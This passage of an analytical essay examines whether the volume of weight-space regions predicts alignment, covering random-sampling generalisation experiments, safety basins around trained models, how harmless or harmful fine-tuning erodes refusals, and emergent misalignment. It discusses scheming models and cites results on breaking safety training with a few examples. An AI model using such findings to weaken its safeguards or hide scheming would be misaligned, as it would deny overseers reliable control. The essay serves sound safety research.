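In the example, the visits even out when $g$ is a million times larger at 70% than at 80%. To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors, within a ten-point range of test accuracy. They ran several walks at once in overlapping ranges, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

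The row for random networks gives the most common test accuracy among fitting networks. The number of networks falls so steeply on either side that a random one would almost certainly score close to this value. Gradient descent used all the training images at each step, and SGD used small batches.

| | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model on MNIST: random | 28.5% | 66.6% | 75.0% |
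| Base model on MNIST: gradient descent | 58.7% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| Base model on MNIST: SGD | 55.9% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Lead of gradient descent over random, in points: | | | |
| Base model, MNIST | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Deeper model, MNIST | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Wider model, MNIST | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Base model, clothing images | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Deeper model, clothing images | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
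| Wider model, clothing images | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Gradient descent's lead shrank each time the training set grew, except for the deeper model on MNIST between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data accumulate.

This conclusion has weaker support if we compare error rates. With the base model on MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. So the accuracy gap on MNIST narrowed partly because both methods were getting closer to 100%. On the clothing images, the error ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

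The gap in volume can also grow while the gap in accuracy shrinks. Pakman and colleagues found that the number of networks at each accuracy peaked more sharply with more data. If the logarithm of that number follows a parabola, its drop from the peak is proportional to the curvature times the square of the distance from the peak. Between 30 and 600 images, the square of gradient descent's lead in accuracy fell by a factor of five. If the curvature rose by more than a factor of five, gradient descent was finding networks in a rarer region at 600 images than at 30.

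The number of images may not explain the earlier conflict by itself either, and the number relative to the size of the network may matter more. The width of the network also affected Yang and colleagues' results, and the base model has 127 weights per image even with 600 images.

### Why more data could favour large, good regions

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data generalise if there are enough data and a much smaller network could explain them. A large network can copy a small one in a huge number of ways. A few of its units reproduce the small network, so their weights have to be close to particular values. The other units need biases that keep their output at 0, but most of the remaining weights then have no effect and can take any value.

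Suppose a copy needs 5,000 weights to each fall within a particular thousandth of their range, while the other weights can take any value. The copies then fill at least 10^−15,000 of the space. A bad network, meaning one with an error rate of 5% or more, fits $n$ random examples with a probability of at most $0.95^n$, so the bad networks that fit the data fill, on average, at most that share of the space. With 100,000 examples, this limit is about 10^−2,200, so these bad networks could still fill more of the space than the copies. With a million examples, it is about 10^−22,300, so the copies fill more than 10^7,000 times as much of the space as the bad networks.

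Madhow and Wang also prove a version for data with some wrong labels, but its guarantee is weak. The upper bound on the error rate is roughly the network's width multiplied by the fraction of wrong labels. For a network of width 100, the bound reaches roughly 100% when 1% of the labels are wrong, so it guarantees nothing.

These theorems cover random sampling, which Madhow and Wang call an unrealistic way to learn. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training also favours large regions. Networks trained on 60 MNIST images got 67.5% of new images right. Networks trained on all 60,000 got 97.7% right, but they lay in smaller regions that training on 60 images never found. More data shrank the large regions of mediocre networks until the regions of better networks were the largest left.

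In these experiments, each tenfold increase in data reduced the greatest distance from the trained network to the edge of its region by about a third. In a network with a million weights, that shrinks the region's volume by more than 180,000 orders of magnitude. These results are compatible with Peleg and Hein's. SGD can do better than a random network that fits the data and still miss the best networks because their regions are so small.

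Gradient-based training can also depart from volume in the other direction, by trapping a network in a solution that generalises worse than high-volume solutions do. One example is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples first and learns to generalise only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorising stage to a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes glass.

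### From images to alignment

None of these experiments compared aligned with misaligned models, so any conclusion about alignment is an inference. The most direct inference, from the trend that Pakman and colleagues found, is that volume may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in situations where it has little relevant training data. For example, a language model may train on billions of ordinary requests without ever having a real chance to take control of the computers it runs on, so the data relevant to that situation may be scarcer than 30 images. A choice as minor as the scale of the initial weights, which changed SGD's accuracy by about 13 points in Peleg and Hein's experiment, could then matter more than volume.

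These tests don't show whether training would produce honest models more or less often than their share of the volume predicts. SGD usually beat random sampling in the tests, but engineers have selected training methods that do well on new images, not ones that produce honest models.

The tests also use new inputs of the same kind as the training data, so a schemer would count as a network that generalises well. Madhow and Wang's theorem therefore can't show that honest networks fill more space than schemers. A close match between SGD and random sampling on 100 test images also can't show that SGD finds honest networks and schemers in proportion to their volumes.

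Networks with equally good test scores can still differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, some through ordinary training and others through sampling from high-volume regions. After both groups memorised some new, noisy data, the high-volume networks still solved about 95% of the original test problems, while the ordinarily trained ones fell to about 75%.

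The departures from volume matter less when the measure ratio is large. In Carlsmith's 50-bit example, where the ratio is about 10^15, a preference ratio of 440 would still leave a factor of more than 10^12. But preference ratios can be much larger. In Pakman and colleagues' experiment, gradient descent ended more than 13 points away from the peak of a distribution that falls off very steeply. Someone who argues from volume to scheming would therefore have to estimate the preference ratio between schemers and honest models, and no such estimate exists.

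The networks in these experiments are also very different from frontier models. The largest that Pakman and colleagues studied had about 150,000 weights, each with only two possible values. The tests of random sampling all compared networks that fit their training data perfectly or nearly so. A language model can't fit ordinary text that closely, because the next word is often unpredictable, so someone first has to decide how low a loss counts as fitting. As the network with four functions shows, that decision alone can change the share of networks that go on behaving well.

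## How much of the neighbourhood of a trained model is aligned

Developers draw random weights only at the start of *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Post-training*, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, starts from the pretrained weights. A measure centred on those weights therefore better reflects the models that post-training can reach than a measure over all random networks does. The simplest such measure comes from adding a small, independent, normally distributed random number to every weight. Researchers can then estimate how often the altered model behaves in a given way.

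### Skills near a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, applied this measure to skills. They define *solution density* as the probability that a random change improves a model's score by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $s$ is the score on a task, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, set to 0.001. The experiment used 500 randomly altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which have between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that scored at least as well as the original was 0% for the smallest model and 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

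These shares are far larger than the one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, but the benchmark for them is 50%. If the score changed in proportion to the change in the weights, half of all changes would help, because every change that helped would have an opposite that hurt. The smallest model, with a share of 0%, is therefore on a peak, and the largest, with about 60%, is on something more like a slope. The share of changes that help by a larger margin is more informative. Gan and Isola found that the share adding at least five percentage points also rose with the size of the model.

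Few of the changes improved performance on every task. Gan and Isola ranked the altered models on seven tasks, including mathematics, chemistry and story writing, and the rankings for different tasks agreed less as models got larger. Most models that improved at one task got worse at another. This matters if alignment means meeting many requirements at once. If 60% of altered models met each of ten independent requirements, only 0.6% would meet all ten.

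Some of the improvement was also superficial. Gan and Isola based a training method on their finding. It tries thousands of random changes, keeps the 50 best models and chooses each answer by a vote among them. The method reached 86.7% on GSM8K with a 3-billion-weight model. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly.

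Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched most of these gains without changing any weights. They added a fixed random number to the score that the model gives each possible next token, then selected and voted as before. On a harder mathematics test, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. With 5,000 draws for each method, the two were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three of the other six.

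So voting can improve results even if the neighbourhood is not full of hidden experts. The challenge is weaker against solution density, which concerns single altered models without voting. The highest densities also came from a model with 32 billion weights, while Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion. They accept that useful structure may exist near the pretrained weights.

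Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest that random search succeeds when a behaviour fills a wide region. They trained models to show nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or applying a letter cipher. For each behaviour, they learned one vector per layer to add to the model's activations on every input. They measured the region's width by how far they could rescale and rotate these vectors before losing half the effect. Random changes to the weights produced a model that reliably improved at the behaviour 17% of the time in the quarter of cases with the widest regions, and never in the quarter with the narrowest. Training had produced the behaviours in both groups, so a behaviour can be easy to train and still be absent from a random sample.

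Even the wide regions are tiny by volume. A typical trained vector kept 90% of its effect when rotated by up to 34 degrees, but in a layer with 4,000 activations, fewer than one in 10^1,000 random directions is within 34 degrees of a given direction. The random search probably found models shifted slightly in the right direction, which counted because Gröger and colleagues required only an improvement.

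### Safety basins

These experiments measured skill at tasks and simple behaviours, not alignment. The nearest equivalent for safety is the share of altered models that still refuse harmful requests. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in four open models, two from the Llama family plus Mistral and Vicuna. The team moved the weights in random directions, in steps scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and gave the altered models 80 harmful requests. All four models kept refusing within some distance of their original weights, a region the paper calls a *safety basin*. Beyond it, refusals collapsed almost at once. Performance on ordinary tasks, by contrast, was highest at the original weights and declined gradually.

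To compare models, Peng and colleagues averaged each model's safety over random steps of up to half the size of its weights. The four original models differed little in ordinary testing, where each complied with at most 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, but Llama 3 had the highest average safety in its neighbourhood and Vicuna the lowest.

An average along lines can be very different from a share of volume, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Suppose the basin of safe models extends a distance of 0.3 from the trained model in every direction. Within a distance of 0.5, 60% of the models along each line are safe. The safe share by volume is 0.6 to the power of the number of weights, which for 7 billion weights is about one in 10^1,550,000,000. Within a distance of 0.29, the safe share is 100%. A claim about "the neighbourhood" of a model therefore means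 little unless it gives a radius.

The floor of the basin may not be completely flat either. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights, or rounding them to fewer bits, consistently made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests more often. Refusal is also only a small part of alignment, and a basin of this kind could surround a scheming model as easily as an honest one.

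In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three trained models in different directions and tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Different random directions gave almost identical results. Performance barely changed near the original weights, then dropped sharply further out. The team then used gradient descent to find the direction that did the most damage. Even the smallest step they tried in that direction wiped out all four abilities.

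Actual fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The direction from one Qwen model to its developers' updated version looked much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin, and ten steps of training on harmful examples led to rapid collapse.

### A direction with almost no volume

Training can move a model in a harmful direction even when nearly all directions are safe. Suppose a model becomes harmful once its weights have moved more than a distance $r$ in one particular direction. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight moves the model in that direction by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many weights there are. The rest of the movement is in directions that don't affect whether the model is harmful.

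| Distance to the harmful region | Share of random changes that reach it |
| --- | --- |
| $\sigma$ | 16% |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.13% |
| $5\sigma$ | 3 × 10^−7 |
| $10\sigma$ | 8 × 10^−24 |

With 7 billion weights and $\sigma = 0.001$, the noise moves the model a total distance of about 84. If the harmful region begins $10\sigma$ away along one direction, it is only 0.01 from the trained model. The noise almost never moves the model into that region, even though the total distance is 8,400 times as large. Even with a million such directions, the share of harmful models would be below 10^−17.

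If the path of fine-tuning has a cosine of 0.1 with the harmful direction, the model becomes harmful after moving a total distance of just 0.1. In the odds identity, the measure ratio favours safe models by about 10^23 to one, but the preference ratio outweighs it. Gradient descent can reach the harmful models because it follows the slope of the loss, however little volume lies in that direction.

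Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that shows how little protection a wide basin gives. Suppose a model with random noise in its weights behaves safely 99% of the time on average. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance $D$, and we add the same noise again, the model still behaves safely at least

$$\Phi\!\left(2.33 - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the time, where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below the given value. For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, the team found a basin with $\sigma = 0.003$. At that width, the guarantee is 91% if fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.003, but only 5% if it moves them by 0.012. The noise itself moves them by about 260.

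The example with one harmful direction meets this limit exactly, so the width of the basin alone can't give a better guarantee. Chen and colleagues also made basins about five times as wide, which would increase the guaranteed distances by the same factor.

### How harmless data can erode safety

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. This is unsurprising, since the loss rewarded harmful answers. Much more surprisingly, in another test by the same researchers, a single pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset meant to be harmless, raised the same model's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

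Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, drew a line in weight space from a model without safety training to the version with it. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to this line, so it did not simply undo the safety training. The model stayed safe over a long range along the line, but quickly became unsafe in the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

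Yang and colleagues then penalised all movement perpendicular to the line. Across training sets with up to 20% harmful examples, this cut the average rate of unsafe responses from 21.5% to 4.1%, with no loss of accuracy on the intended task. But a direction can't be harmful just because it is perpendicular to the line, even if penalising such movement helps in practice. Nearly every direction in weight space is perpendicular to any given line, including the random directions that Peng and colleagues found harmless.

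*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with the reason one might expect fine-tuning on unrelated tasks to be safe. If safety depends on only $d$ directions in a space of $n$ weights, a random update has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions, because random directions are nearly orthogonal. With 1,000 such directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million.

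Real updates are not random, and Springer and colleagues argue that they can end up in the sensitive directions even if they start out avoiding them. Over a short training time $t$, gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights by roughly

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

where $g$ is the slope of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ is its table of second derivatives. The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions while the second term does, because the slope changes as the weights move.

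For example, take one weight $x$ that matters for the new task and one weight $y$ that matters for safety, both starting at 0. Let the fine-tuning loss be

$$\tfrac12(x-1)^2 + \tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac12 xy$$

At the start, the slope in the direction of $y$ is zero, so only $x$ moves, and a developer who checked only the first step would see no problem. As $x$ grows, the last term creates a slope in the direction of $y$, and training lowers $y$ too. Early in training, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $-t^2/4$. If the damage to safety is proportional to $y^2$, it grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage.

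Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first step barely moves the model along them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. The damage they describe as inevitable is inevitable only under these conditions. They did not measure the bending in real models because doing so takes too much computation.

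Instead, they tested whether finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning of two small models, the overlap was high for data containing bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and low for ordinary tasks. But it failed to pick out the case closest to the puzzle, a set of 100 Alpaca examples with nothing openly harmful in them, which the team had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The overlap was also a poor guide when the team used LoRA, a popular method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank.

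In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, choosing those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, or a random set. All three sets weakened safety by similar amounts. Compliance with harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. So a few unusual examples that conflict with safety can't fully explain the damage.

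Guo and colleagues also found that safety training had made the measured curvature for safety about 100 times smaller, whereas Springer's theorem assumes sharp curvature at the start. Fine-tuning then raised it again in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in the final one. Their measure may exaggerate both changes because it uses the slope of the refusal probability, which is close to zero whenever the model is almost certain to refuse.

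They found that the damage was easy to reverse. The fine-tuned models still had a signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it. A few safety examples brought refusals back, and starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase cut compliance by 50% without changing the weights. Safe and unsafe versions of a model can therefore be close together, with only a small change needed to turn either one into the other.

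There may be many such paths, because *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier research in which freezing the weights most important for safety did not keep a model safe during fine-tuning. Openly harmful data interferes with refusal more directly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained a Llama model on ten harmful examples and found that the updates increasingly changed the directions that control refusal.

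### General and narrow misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on topics outside the training data. Betley and co-authors found by accident that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. A narrow solution, in which the model misbehaved only when writing code, would also have fit the training data.

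Geometry suggests one reason why training might favour the general solution. Suppose that misbehaving everywhere requires a movement of $3\sigma$ in one direction, and that misbehaving only on the training topic requires the same movement plus another $3\sigma$ in a perpendicular direction, to confine the effect to that topic. Random noise then produces the general solution about 740 times as often as the narrow one. The general solution is also closer to the original model by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so training can reach it with a smaller change.

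Some evidence suggests that real models work this way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Soligo and co-authors argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrower solutions by training one model on one topic with 29 learning schedules. No run combined an equal or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other topics. This fits the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach, although all 29 runs used variants of the same method, which may share a bias.

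Gröger and colleagues found that, across 17 ordinary tasks, the part of a LoRA update that was the same for every input, a constant vector, was enough to produce 85% of the improvement. If harmful fine-tuning also adds nearly the same vector for every input, that vector will affect answers on other topics too, unless something in the model cancels it.

Separating the two solutions can be difficult. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a small set of directions, associated with the model's persona, from its activations throughout fine-tuning. The broad misalignment disappeared, but the model also failed completely to learn the narrow task. When the researchers instead stopped the weights from changing along the same directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without any restriction. The two interventions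 trained different parts of the model, so the comparison is not exact, but restricting the weights did not prevent the misalignment.

The general solution is also not fully general. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each of 822 prompts and the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

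The misaligned models did not all move in the same direction either. Li and colleagues compared the activation changes that accompanied misalignment in models trained on different data. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Different harmful data sets therefore seem to lead to different regions, so measuring the size of one region would not give the misaligned share of the neighbourhood.

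It is also unclear how stable these regions are. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the same model back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour with further fine-tuning.
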